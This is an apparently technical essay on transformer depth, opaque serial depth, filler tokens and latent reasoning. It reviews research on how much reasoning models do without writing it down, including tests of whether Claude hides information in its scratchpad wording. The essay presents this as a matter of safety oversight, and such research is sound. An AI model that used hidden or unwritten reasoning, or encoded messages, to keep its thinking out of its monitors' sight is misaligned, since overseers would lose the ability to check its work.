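|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 tokens | 128 |
| 80 | 262,144 tokens | about 2.1 billion |
| 100 | about 8.4 million tokens | about 2.2 trillion |

(The paper gives 107 and about 440,000 tokens for 32 and 80 layers because it leaves out the rounding.) Adding four layers doubles the string length, and adding two doubles the graph size. However, the graph method uses $n^3$ blank tokens for a graph of $n$ points, so 1,000 points would take a billion tokens. A real model's context length would limit the graph size long before its number of layers did.

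Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*. They show that a fixed number of attention layers can do about as much as a fixed number of rounds in a standard model of distributed computing, where many machines work separately and exchange messages between rounds. They then use algorithms from that field to show that logarithmic depth is enough for several basic tasks.

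Mozer and colleagues object that a proof of this kind shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* partly answers this with experiments. The researchers trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, built from the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. For each model, they recorded the furthest position at which it was still right at least 95% of the time, and kept the best of several training runs.

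In models with 6 to 24 layers, the depth $d$ needed to reach length $n$ followed

$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$

with a correlation ($r^2$) of 0.93. By this fit, six layers reach about 23 tokens and 24 layers about 310. Training needed 4.8 layers for each doubling, close to the 4 in the theorem. Widening the vectors of a six-layer model helped far less, with each doubling of the width adding only about seven tokens.

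The experiment shows that training can find a solution that scales like the shortcut. But these models were trained on a single task and given the correct answer at every position, so the result doesn't show that a general language model has found such a solution.

### What the theorems mean for a model with 100 layers

The TC0 bound describes what happens as inputs grow without limit. It implies that a given model must eventually fail at some tasks, but it does not give the input length at which the model fails. At any fixed length, a large enough lookup table can solve any problem in very few steps. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that practical transformers may solve hard problems easily when the input is short.

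In the table above, the limit for a 100-layer model tracking five shuffled objects is at least about 8.4 million instructions, so the TC0 bound does not explain why such a model would lose track after fifty. The model may not have learned the shortcut, or it may not apply it reliably alongside its other computations.

The shortcut works because however many permutations a layer combines, the result is still one of the same 120. But when a program changes a large memory at each step, there may be no quicker way to work out the combined effect of a thousand steps than to run them. Complexity theorists have identified many problems that seem to lack a shortcut, including checking Horn clauses for contradictions and working out the output of an arbitrary circuit. If a widely held conjecture is true, even a depth that grows as a power of the logarithm of the input length is not enough to solve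 them.

On problems where each step depends on the one before, a model with 100 layers might run out of layers after a few hundred steps. No theorem gives this figure, because a layer can sometimes do several steps of an algorithm at once, and an approximate answer may need fewer steps than an exact one.

Researchers disagree about how many useful tasks are inherently serial. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu et al., 2026) argues that mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making all include inherently serial problems, and that highly parallel designs therefore face a fundamental limit. But real tasks of these kinds usually combine serial and parallel work. For example, a proof may depend on a chain of thirty steps, each involving a wide search that a transformer can do in parallel. The depth limit applies to the length of the chain, not the total amount of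 work.

### Measuring depth in real models

Counting layers is a crude way to compare designs, since a "layer" can contain almost anything. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose counting the steps of a circuit instead. They see this measure as useful for safety because the fewer steps a model can take in a row without writing anything down, the more its written reasoning should reveal.

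Their definition starts from a circuit for the whole computation, in which the output of each forward pass feeds into the next. Someone then marks the points that people can read, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. The depth of any function $f$ in the circuit is

$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C} \, \max_{P \in C} \, \text{Length}(P)$

where $C$ ranges over the circuits of reasonable size that compute $f$, and $P$ over the paths through each one. Opaque serial depth is the largest such value for any readable point, when $f$ computes that point from the readable points before it. Put simply, it is the longest stretch of consecutive steps that the model cannot avoid between one readable token and the next.

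Each gate takes at most two inputs, so adding four numbers takes 2 steps and adding 1,152 takes 11. Nobody can search all possible circuits for the shallowest one, but any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, ranging from 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. They also published a program that calculates bounds in seconds, while the hand calculation can take hours, but the program's bounds are about 28% higher.

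For the smallest Gemma 3, the bound on depth for a text of $T$ tokens is $4370 + 8 \log_2 T$. The second term arises because attention has to add up values from the whole text. When each addition counts as a step, the length of the text therefore affects depth, but only slightly. At the maximum of 32,768 tokens, the second term comes to 120 steps, less than 3% of the total.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, refines the measure. It lets a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, which merges many small steps, and sets rules for which points count as readable. A token counts as readable if the model first learned it from human-made text or media and nobody has since retrained the model to treat it as another kind of data. Reinforcement learning doesn't disqualify a token, even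 if the resulting chain of thought is hard to follow. This rule is meant to let developers calculate the depth before training a model.

For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens, their estimate is

$L \times (4 \lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17)$

A 100-layer model with vectors as wide as GPT-3's would have a depth of about 9,300 when processing a million tokens. A detailed count for the smallest Gemma 3 gives a depth of at most 1,954, less than half of DeepMind's figure for the same network. Absolute depths therefore mean little unless they are calculated by the same method, and Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's.

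By their measure, no open model that reasons in a chain of thought exceeds 17,000. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token, and it would double only every three to four years if trends in training compute continue. Developers have made reasoning longer mainly by having models write more.

Sheffield and colleagues have no such figures for closed models. After the reports about Astra's design, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of the computation graphs of its frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That rules out a very large jump in depth, but OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, and Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as those earlier models.

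The result for the same network can depend heavily on what counts as readable. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) applied the DeepMind program to a model that drafts a block of text and revises it over many passes, handing on both draft tokens and vectors. If people cannot read what passes between the drafts, the model's depth is up to 608,016, which is 28.6 times the 21,235 of the matching ordinary model. If they can, its depth is 23,571, close to that of the ordinary model.

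Some long paths also have nothing to do with reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, scores unusually high on the Redwood measure because each of its 61 layers performs two repeated normalisations of about 100 steps each, for a total of 12,200 steps. Each normalisation handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so Sheffield and colleagues treat the high score as a flaw in their definition. Without those steps, the model's longest path would be 25% shorter.

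## How much reasoning models do without writing it down

A model with around 100 layers can do a good deal of reasoning between one written word and the next. The depth theorems do not show how much of this capacity a trained model uses, or whether it uses the earlier results retained through attention when computing later tokens. Researchers have tested both questions by decoding and altering the vectors inside models.

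Some of these experiments support stronger claims than others. A result is stored if it is present in the vectors that later tokens can attend to. It is readable if a researcher can decode it from those vectors. The model uses it only if changing the result would change the output. Even then, the model might have recomputed the result from the text at a later token, unless the experiment changed only the vectors at earlier tokens.

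### Dots between the question and the answer

Filler tokens allow an unusually clean test of unwritten reasoning, because they contain no information about the problem. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The models had to answer without a chain of thought. In some runs, the researchers put a row of dots or a counting sequence between the question and the answer.

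| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler → filler | Kimi K2, no filler → filler |
|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact and add a given number | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Recall two facts and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Recall a name and give one of its letters | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected from the access rule, because those tokens cannot attend to a question that comes after them. Scrambled sequences helped less than orderly ones. DeepSeek's net gain on two facts was small, but filler turned about 9% of its answers from wrong to right, so it must have turned many others from right to wrong. The effect is not universal among large models, since Qwen 3 480B gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

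Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to find out what the models computed at the dots. This method applies a model's final output step to a vector from a middle layer to show which tokens the model would predict from it. With ten dots, DeepSeek's first addend was most readable at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both addends were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

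The researchers then tested whether the model used these results. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and replaced the cached keys and values at the dots of one question with those from the other, leaving the question itself unchanged. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th in DeepSeek's ranking of possible next tokens. On the equations, it rose from 236th to 15th. In the two-fact task, replacing only the 12 positions where the first addend was most often readable had 93% of the effect of replacing the whole filler region, while replacing the other 41 had little effect.

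Here the models stored content that researchers could read and that later tokens used. But the model gave the other question's answer outright in only 13% of the one-fact pairs and 6% of the equation pairs. The final token can also attend directly to the question, so the dots only partly determine the answer. Brauer and colleagues also chose tasks whose intermediate results are single numbers or names, which are the easiest kind to find.

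When the model worked on the equations without filler dots, the intermediate values appeared one above another in the layers at the answer token. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order up the layers but were spread over many positions. In a written chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This comparison comes from averaged images of one task, but it agrees with the theory of padding, in which blank tokens allow more computation in parallel but no more steps in sequence. The chain of equations was presumably short enough to fit in DeepSeek's 60 or so layers even without the dots, and the extra positions made the model more likely to solve it correctly.

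*LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023) reported no benefit from filler tokens for the older models GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that small transformers could learn to use dots as filler tokens if they trained on chains of thought that split into parallel parts. Dots gave no improvement on the longer inputs when the training data instead contained chains of thought adapted to each problem.

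Recent models can benefit from filler tokens without any such special training. In Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* (2025), filler raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition maths problems that it had to answer immediately. Repeating the problem several times helped about as much. Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect Opus's vectors, so this result shows only that the extra positions were useful.

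A model can also produce the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues instructed Kimi K2.5, which was trained to reason in writing, to output meaningless tokens instead of reasoning. It complied in 71% of attempts, and in those attempts 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 46%.

### Recalling two facts in one pass

Some questions need a fact that neither the question nor the answer mentions. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested such questions on Anthropic's Claude models with a technique called the Jacobian lens. For each layer $l$, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream at one token affects the final layer at that token and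 later ones, on average:

$J^l = \mathbb{E}\left[\dfrac{\partial x_{t'}^{\text{final}}}{\partial x_t^l}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$

The average runs over token positions in a thousand texts. Multiplying a vector by $J^l$ and then applying the model's output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vector tends to make the model say the high-scoring words, now or later. The method also gives a direction in the residual stream for each word, so researchers can replace one concept in a vector with another.

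On the web question, "spider" was readable in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models they compared, gave the matching new answer in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the model had used the concept before it had the answer. This is evidence against the trivial explanation that the spider direction already contained some of the answer "8".

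Models can also complete longer chains of steps in one pass. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", Opus 4.5 gave the correct answer, 49. In the lens, 21 reached the top of the ranking about 71% of the way up the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only at the end. If every step took 8% of the depth, a whole pass would fit about a dozen. One sum is too little evidence for a general figure, but it suggests that trained models fit far fewer steps into a pass than their layer counts theoretically allow.

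These swaps changed the vectors at every token position, so they show that Claude used results it had not written down, but not that it retrieved them from earlier tokens.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used older models to show how two-step recall fails. They tested six Llama and Pythia models, with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters, on 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They removed questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, as when it completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". They then collected cases in which a model knew both facts separately but failed the combined question. For example, it could name John Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" and Yoko Ono as Lennon's wife, but could not name the wife of the song's performer.

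Biran and colleagues read the vectors by inserting them into a different prompt that led the model to describe what each one represented. At the word "Imagine", the link to Lennon usually became readable in the early layers. Links like this were readable in 46–75% of the questions that a model got right and 41–78% of those it got wrong. So even when a model answered incorrectly, it had often retrieved the link but then did not use it.

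Biran and colleagues suggest that the model identifies Lennon too late. It then has to look up his wife in the remaining layers, which may not contain that fact even if earlier layers do. In Llama 3 8B, intermediate answers like Lennon first became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model was right and 11.9 when it was wrong. In two of the six models, however, they appeared slightly earlier when the model was wrong.

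In a stronger test, the researchers gave the models the feedback that a transformer lacks. They copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token, then ran the rest of the pass again. This "back-patching" corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and on which token they patched, and about 58% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The weights and the text were unchanged, so these models already had what they needed to answer, but the order of their layers kept them from using it.

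The repair rates are upper bounds, because Biran and colleagues counted a failure as repaired if any choice of layers worked. A 32-layer model offers 496 ways to copy from a later layer to an earlier one, so some will produce the right answer by luck. Nobody knows in advance which pair of layers to choose, and Biran and colleagues expect a written chain of thought to work far better than their method. But these models had never trained with this kind of feedback, and training might make the method more dependable.

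Newer models can sometimes manage longer chains in one pass. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop* (2026) found that filler greatly improved this kind of recall in the most capable models. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary, counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions with three linked facts from 18% to 34%.

### Preparing for later words

Attention would retain little of value if models computed only what they needed for the next word. Rhyming verse is a good test of whether they plan ahead, because a writer has to choose the rhyme before reaching the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the line "The soldier marched into the night," and it continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." They could already read the word "fight" in Claude's internal activations at the start of the second line. When they swapped it for "light", the line ended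 in "morning light", so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it. They again made the swap at every position, so Claude may have carried its plan forward from the start of the line or chosen the same rhyme again at each word.

How far ahead a model plans seems to depend on what it was trained to do. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed models' hidden vectors into short codes and measured how much information the codes carried about later tokens. On strings from a formal grammar, that information was mainly about the next few tokens, but on a task that rewards working backwards from the end, it extended much further ahead.

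In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguished two explanations for why a model's computation at one token is useful at later ones. The model might compute something that only a later token needs, which they call pre-caching. Or the features that help predict the next word might also happen to be useful later, which they call breadcrumbs.

Ordinary training encourages pre-caching, because an error at a later token also adjusts the computation at the earlier tokens it attended to. Wu and colleagues blocked that signal in what they call myopic training. A myopic model can still attend to earlier tokens, but it isn't trained to make the computation at those tokens useful for later ones.

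They first tried a toy task in which preparation pays. At each position $n$, a two-layer transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$ that is either 0 or 1, and has to output

$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$

When the switch is on, the model needs the sines of the previous ten numbers, which are much easier to compute one by one as the numbers arrive than all at once. With the switch on 30% of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003, while the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. The sines were readable in the ordinary model's first layer at the positions where the numbers arrived, although they were of no use there.

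Wu and colleagues got a different result when they trained several versions of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on ordinary English and measured their prediction error.

| Version of GPT-2 | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens' keys and values | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens reduced the error by 2.05, and the myopic model kept 94% of that improvement. GPT-2 therefore seems to do little computation specifically to help with later tokens, and mostly reuses what it computed for earlier predictions. The comparison does not show how much of this reused information is reasoning, because blocking the keys and values also hides the earlier words themselves.

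The gap between ordinary and myopic training widened with size in the Pythia family, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Today's leading models are far larger, so the GPT-2 result probably understates how much they prepare. The texts were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves few later tokens to prepare for. In a multiplication task, Wu and colleagues found signs that pre-caching lets a model compute at filler tokens. That would make sense, since a filler token such as a dot has no useful next word to predict.

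### Stored, readable and unused

Claude can keep a topic active while writing about something else. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" and sometimes "lemon". In another trial, they told it to work out $3^2 - 2$ while copying the same sentence. At the same point, the lens showed "nine" in the later layers and "seven" in still later ones.

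The sum is more revealing. "Nine" appears again before "seven", which would be unnecessary if Claude had finished the sum at an earlier token and retrieved the result. This suggests that Claude was redoing the sum as it copied, which is the duplicated work that Lunt complained about. The lens does not prove this, since a later token could have retrieved both numbers.

Finding a concept in a model's vectors is poor evidence that the model is using it for the task at hand. In one test, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its vectors while it read the question that followed. When asked to name the language, it answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when its task was to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Over eight passages, the swap changed the answers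 to the questions on almost every trial but left the continuations largely unaffected, even though "Spanish" was readable in the vectors in all these conditions.

A model may also store and use a result that the lens misses. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, although no character count was readable with the lens. When the researchers asked Claude for the number of characters, numbers became readable at many positions. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to single words, and the directions it identifies account for only about 6–7% of the variation in Claude's vectors for a concept.

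Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude could retrieve something from earlier tokens. They told it that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to its vectors throughout the user's message, and asked what it detected. Sonnet 4.5 named the concept in most trials. The researchers had changed only the vectors at tokens before the answer, so Claude must have got the word from the cache. It did not mention lightning earlier in its reply, which means that the concept stayed in the cache until Claude used it to answer the question.

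This agrees with the Qwen experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, and also relies on an artificial signal. A model's own intermediate results may be weaker signals, and the model usually isn't prompted to search for them.

### What the cache carries without the text

A model's vectors for a question can also retain the effect of text that the model can no longer attend to. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, had a model read worked examples before a question, then deleted the examples from the cache and kept only the vectors for the question. Accuracy was 58.4% with no examples, 63.4% with examples and 62.3% with examples that were deleted before the model answered, so the question's vectors retained nearly four-fifths of the benefit. Some of that benefit may be familiarity with the type of question rather than reasoning about it, but the model had stored it and used it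 without the original words.

Fu and colleagues then asked whether one model could use another's cache. They trained a network, the fuser, that combines the keys and values of a "sharer" model with those of a "receiver" and adds the result to the receiver's cache. The receiver was Qwen3-0.6B, and both models stayed frozen during training. For comparison, the sharer wrote a short analysis of the question for the receiver to read. Across three different sharers, the receiver's average accuracy was 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher with the fused cache than with the written analysis. Using the fused cache was also faster, because the sharer did not have to write anything.

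The fuser was trained on 500,000 examples, while the text method used only prompting, so this result doesn't isolate what a model loses when it puts its thoughts into words. Fu and colleagues also ran two control conditions that allow the effects to be separated. The figures below are averages over their four benchmarks.

| What Qwen3-0.6B had to work with | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 37.0% |
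| Extra training, no second model | 41.5% |
| Written analysis from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.6% |
| Fused cache from a second copy of itself | 46.4% |
| Fused cache from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.0% |

Extra training alone brought the receiver almost level with the text method. Using a second copy of the same model as the sharer then added nearly five points, even though the copy had computed the same vectors from the same question. That gain must come from the fuser, a trained network almost as large as the receiver, processing those vectors further. Using a different model as the sharer added only another 1.5 points.

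The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much meaning is lost in text. It does show that a separate network can use a model's cached vectors, and that a small model's cache supports better answers than the model alone reaches in one pass.

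## Written chains of thought as the way back

Attention lets higher layers reuse earlier results, but the early layers of a plain transformer can get a late result only if the model writes it down as a token. A written chain of thought does this hundreds or thousands of times. In theory this removes the limit on depth, but it takes many forward passes. It is less clear how much the model loses by reducing each late result to one token.

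### How a token resets the depth

At the end of a forward pass through $L$ layers, the software turns the final vector at token $t$ into a probability for every word in the vocabulary, picks one, and looks up that word's vector in a table:

$p = \text{softmax}(U x_t^{L+1}), \qquad y_{t+1} \sim p, \qquad x_{t+1}^1 = E[y_{t+1}]$

Here $U$ is the output matrix, $y_{t+1}$ is the chosen token and $E$ is the table of token vectors. The vector that enters layer 1 at the new position therefore depends on the computation of all $L$ layers at the previous position. Every layer at the new position can use this vector, and so can layer 1 at every later position. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero.

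In one pass, a model with $L$ layers can compute a chain of at most $L$ results that each depend on the previous one. If it writes $T$ tokens before its answer, it runs $T+1$ passes, so the chain can contain up to $L(T+1)$ results. For a model with 28 layers and 1,000 written tokens, that is 28,028. But only the chosen token is passed back to layer 1. If the model gave "cup 2" a probability of 60% and "cup 3" a probability of 40%, layer 1 receives whichever was chosen, without the probabilities.

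The five shuffled objects become easy once the model writes the row after each instruction.

| Step | Row the model reads | Instruction it reads | Row it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCDE | Swap the first two | BACDE |
| 2 | BACDE | Move the last to the front | EBACD |
| 3 | EBACD | Swap the first two | BEACD |

Suppose the vocabulary has one token for each of the 120 possible rows. At each step, attention fetches the latest row and the next instruction, and the feed-forward block looks up the new row, so step 3,000 takes no more layers than step 3. Handling 1,000 permutations this way takes only a few layers but 1,000 passes, one after another. The parallel shortcut from the depth theorems would handle them in a single pass but would need 45 layers.

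### What the model can solve with more steps

Li and colleagues prove that with $T$ written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ gates can. In their construction, each written token is the output of one gate. The position vector at each step gives the type of the next gate and identifies its inputs. Attention fetches the input values from the text, the feed-forward block computes the gate, and the model writes the result. For example, to compute "(not A) and B" when A is 0 and B is 1, the model writes 1 for the "not" gate, then 1 for the "and" gate. The construction allows a different model for each input length, as is usual for circuits.

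Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, use one model for all lengths and compare it with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine, including which way it moved along the tape. To find the symbol at the machine's current location, the model adds up all the moves so far and looks for the last step that wrote there. If $\text{CoT}(t)$ is the class of problems that transformers can solve with $t$ written steps on an input of length $n$, then

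$\text{TIME}(t) \subseteq \text{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\text{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2)$

$\text{TIME}(t)$ contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about $t$ steps, and the tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors. A separate bound limits how much memory such a transformer can use.

| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
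| About $\log n$ | At most the problems solvable with memory that grows as $\log n$ |
| About $n$ | All regular languages, including the five shuffled objects |
| About $n^2$ | Also whether a path connects two points in a network with one-way links |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time |

The positive results assume idealised attention and a slightly more general form of the usual rescaling. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on its number of steps can simulate any Turing machine. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes probably takes too much compute to be practical.

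Very short chains add little in these theorems. Li and colleagues explain why with a counting argument. Ten tokens with two possible values each can form only 1,024 different chains, so a circuit can try them all at once and keep the one in which every token follows from those before it. With $c \log_2 n$ such tokens, the number of chains is $n^c$, which is still polynomial. In a real model, though, writing even a single word can help. In the two-step recall failures that Biran and colleagues studied, writing "John Lennon" would have given the early layers the name they needed.

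Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks in three ways. Some models learned only from the final answer, some learned to output the running result at each input token but never read these outputs back, and some wrote the running results as a chain of thought. For the five shuffled objects, only the models that wrote a chain did well. The others mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing one of five numbers. On addition modulo 7, which a transformer can do in parallel, shallow models that output the running results without reading them back also did well unless the inputs were long.

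The models that output running results had the same labels as the models with a chain, so the extra information in those labels does not explain the difference. Reading the results back is the better explanation. However, the chains were designed by hand, so the experiment shows that a suitable chain works but not how a general model would find one.

### How narrow the route is

The usual objection to written reasoning is that a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, while a hidden vector can hold tens of thousands. Real text averages only a few bits per token (its entropy), because the preceding text makes many words predictable. At three bits per token, a model would need to write about 13,700 tokens to match the 40,960-bit residual vector of Gemma 3-4B.

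A predictable token is still useful to layer 1 if predicting it takes a hundred layers, so entropy is the wrong measure of what the early layers gain. In the constructions of Li and colleagues and of Merrill and Sabharwal, the input determines every token. Anyone with enough computing time could predict the whole chain, so its entropy is zero. Yet these chains extend what a transformer can solve from problems in TC0 to every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

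Each written token can carry at most 16.6 bits into layer 1, which can distinguish at most 100,000 cases per token. But the gate-by-gate proof uses only one bit per token, so this limit need not prevent a model from solving a problem if it can write enough tokens. Writing more tokens takes more time, and accuracy may fall if the chain becomes very long.

Attention also carries information forward, alongside the token. In one online exchange about whether neuralese would inevitably replace written reasoning, a sceptic asked how much a model would gain from removing the token, given that attention already offers thousands of dimensions. Another participant answered that it would gain a lot, because only the text returns to the start of the network. A third called this restriction silly, because the computer finishes layer 100 at one token before it begins layer 1 at the next, so it could easily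 pass on more than the text.

The reply is correct that the route is missing, but it does not show that adding it would help much. Suppose layer 60 of a 100-layer model works out a plan with five parts. Layers 61 to 100 can read that plan from the cache at every later token and write it out one word at a time. After 50 tokens, up to 830 bits of the plan have reached layer 1, and the cache still holds the rest. The model loses only the chance to have layers 1 to 60 work on the parts it has not yet written. That loss is serious if those layers hold a fact or skill that the later layers lack, but small if the next step needs only a conclusion that fits in a few words.

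Another participant pointed out that if a token carries too little information, a developer could make each token stand for more text instead of using vectors. Each pass would then return more information, and the chain could stay readable.

### What a model gains from writing in words

Converting each result to a token discards information, but it also removes small errors. Suppose the final vector is slightly off, but "cup 2" still has the highest score. If the software picks the highest-scoring token, the next pass starts from the same table entry as it would have without the error. A vector fed directly back into the model would carry its error into the next pass. Digital electronics similarly avoids accumulating noise by restoring each signal to a clean 0 or 1.

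This doesn't help when the model writes the wrong token. With a 0.1% chance of error at each step and no corrections, a chain of 1,000 steps is entirely correct only 37% of the time. But a written mistake stays in the text, where the model can find it later.

Tokens also make it easy to try alternatives, whereas a deterministic chain of vectors gives the same result every time. The software can pick a less likely token, run a hundred chains from the same question and keep the best answer, or return to a promising point and branch from there.

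Xu and Sato (2026) prove in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* that this randomness can be an advantage in problems such as counting how many combinations of choices satisfy a set of constraints. Exact counting is often infeasible, but for some of these problems a random method can get close. It draws sample solutions, estimates what fraction make a particular first choice, fixes that choice, and repeats for the next one. The product of these fractions estimates the share of all solutions that a single solution represents, and the inverse of that share estimates the total. They show that a chain of thought with random sampling can carry out such methods, including in cases where deterministic latent reasoning cannot feasibly get the exact count.

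To their knowledge, this is the first formal result in favour of written chains. It depends on comparing a random process with a deterministic one, so the advantage may come more from randomness than from words. A latent model could also use randomness if a developer added noise to its vectors. The same paper proves advantages for latent reasoning on problems with many parallel parts.

Training data is a more practical advantage of written reasoning. People have written down vast numbers of proofs, calculations and arguments, so a language model has seen many examples of useful intermediate steps before any training in reasoning begins. No comparable collection of useful hidden vectors exists. A model can also train on all the tokens in a written text in parallel.

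Critics reply that English evolved for communication between people and is unlikely to be the most efficient code for a machine. That is plausible, but some of its redundancy may help catch errors. Language may also encourage a model to reason in separate logical steps. In a quick, informal measurement, a participant in the online exchange found that chains of thought had lower entropy than most text that language models generate. This fits the idea, but the participant was not confident in the explanation.

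### Whether the text alone is enough

If the written chain contains everything important, a model should be able to continue from the text without its old internal vectors. To test this, researchers have to change the wording, the amount of text or the model that reads it. If they only delete the cache and give the same text back to the same model, it rebuilds the same vectors.

Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* tests whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet hides important information in the wording of its reasoning. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase the reasoning, which should destroy some of that information if it exists, and trained a base model on the paraphrases. On a set of maths problems called MATH, this model did about as well as one trained on the originals. Paraphrasing the reasoning in separate chunks, which made the style less consistent, gave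 slightly worse results.

A paraphraser may leave part of a hidden code intact, so the result only roughly limits how much such a code could contribute. If paraphrasing broke only a fifth of the code, the full code would contribute about five times the measured loss, or around 7 percentage points, compared with more than 50 from writing a chain of thought at all.

This is good evidence that the reasoning depends mostly on the meaning of the text, but it is little evidence about the role of old activations, because the newly trained model built its own cache as it reasoned and nobody interfered with it. A commenter on the post proposed a more direct test, in which a second model paraphrases each chunk while Claude is still reasoning, so that Claude continues from words it did not write. The commenter then noticed that the researchers had tried an exploratory version, with bad results. That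 could mean that the exact wording matters, or only that unfamiliar wording disrupts the model's reasoning.

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave chains of thought written by three open models to four weaker models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the weaker models given the complete chain came within 0.2 percentage points of the accuracy of the model that wrote it. On logic puzzles, they came within 3.6 points. One of the weaker models, Qwen3-0.6B, solves only 16% of the AIME problems by itself.

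Much of this success is copying. When the weaker models had to answer at once from part of an AIME chain, 94.5% of their first correct answers came after the correct answer had appeared in the text, but when they could continue the reasoning, 88% came before it appeared. The weaker models could have solved some of those problems alone, but accuracy also generally rose as they received more of the chain. On the logic puzzles, models that could keep reasoning had seen an average of 38% of the parts of the answer when they first got it right, compared with 83% for those that had to answer at once. A partial chain therefore contains useful work that a different network can continue without any of the original's vectors.

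*Reasoning Relay* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cut chains of thought on MATH problems partway and had a weaker model finish them. The cuts came at 25%, 50% and 75% of each chain's total log-probability, and these percentages measure how much of the chain's unpredictable content has already appeared.

| Model that starts (accuracy alone) | Model that finishes (accuracy alone) | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
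|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B (68.1%) | Gemma 3-1B (36.3%) | 41.8% | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| Gemma 3-4B (68.1%) | Llama 3.1-8B (47.8%) | 43.6% | 53.2% | 63.8% |
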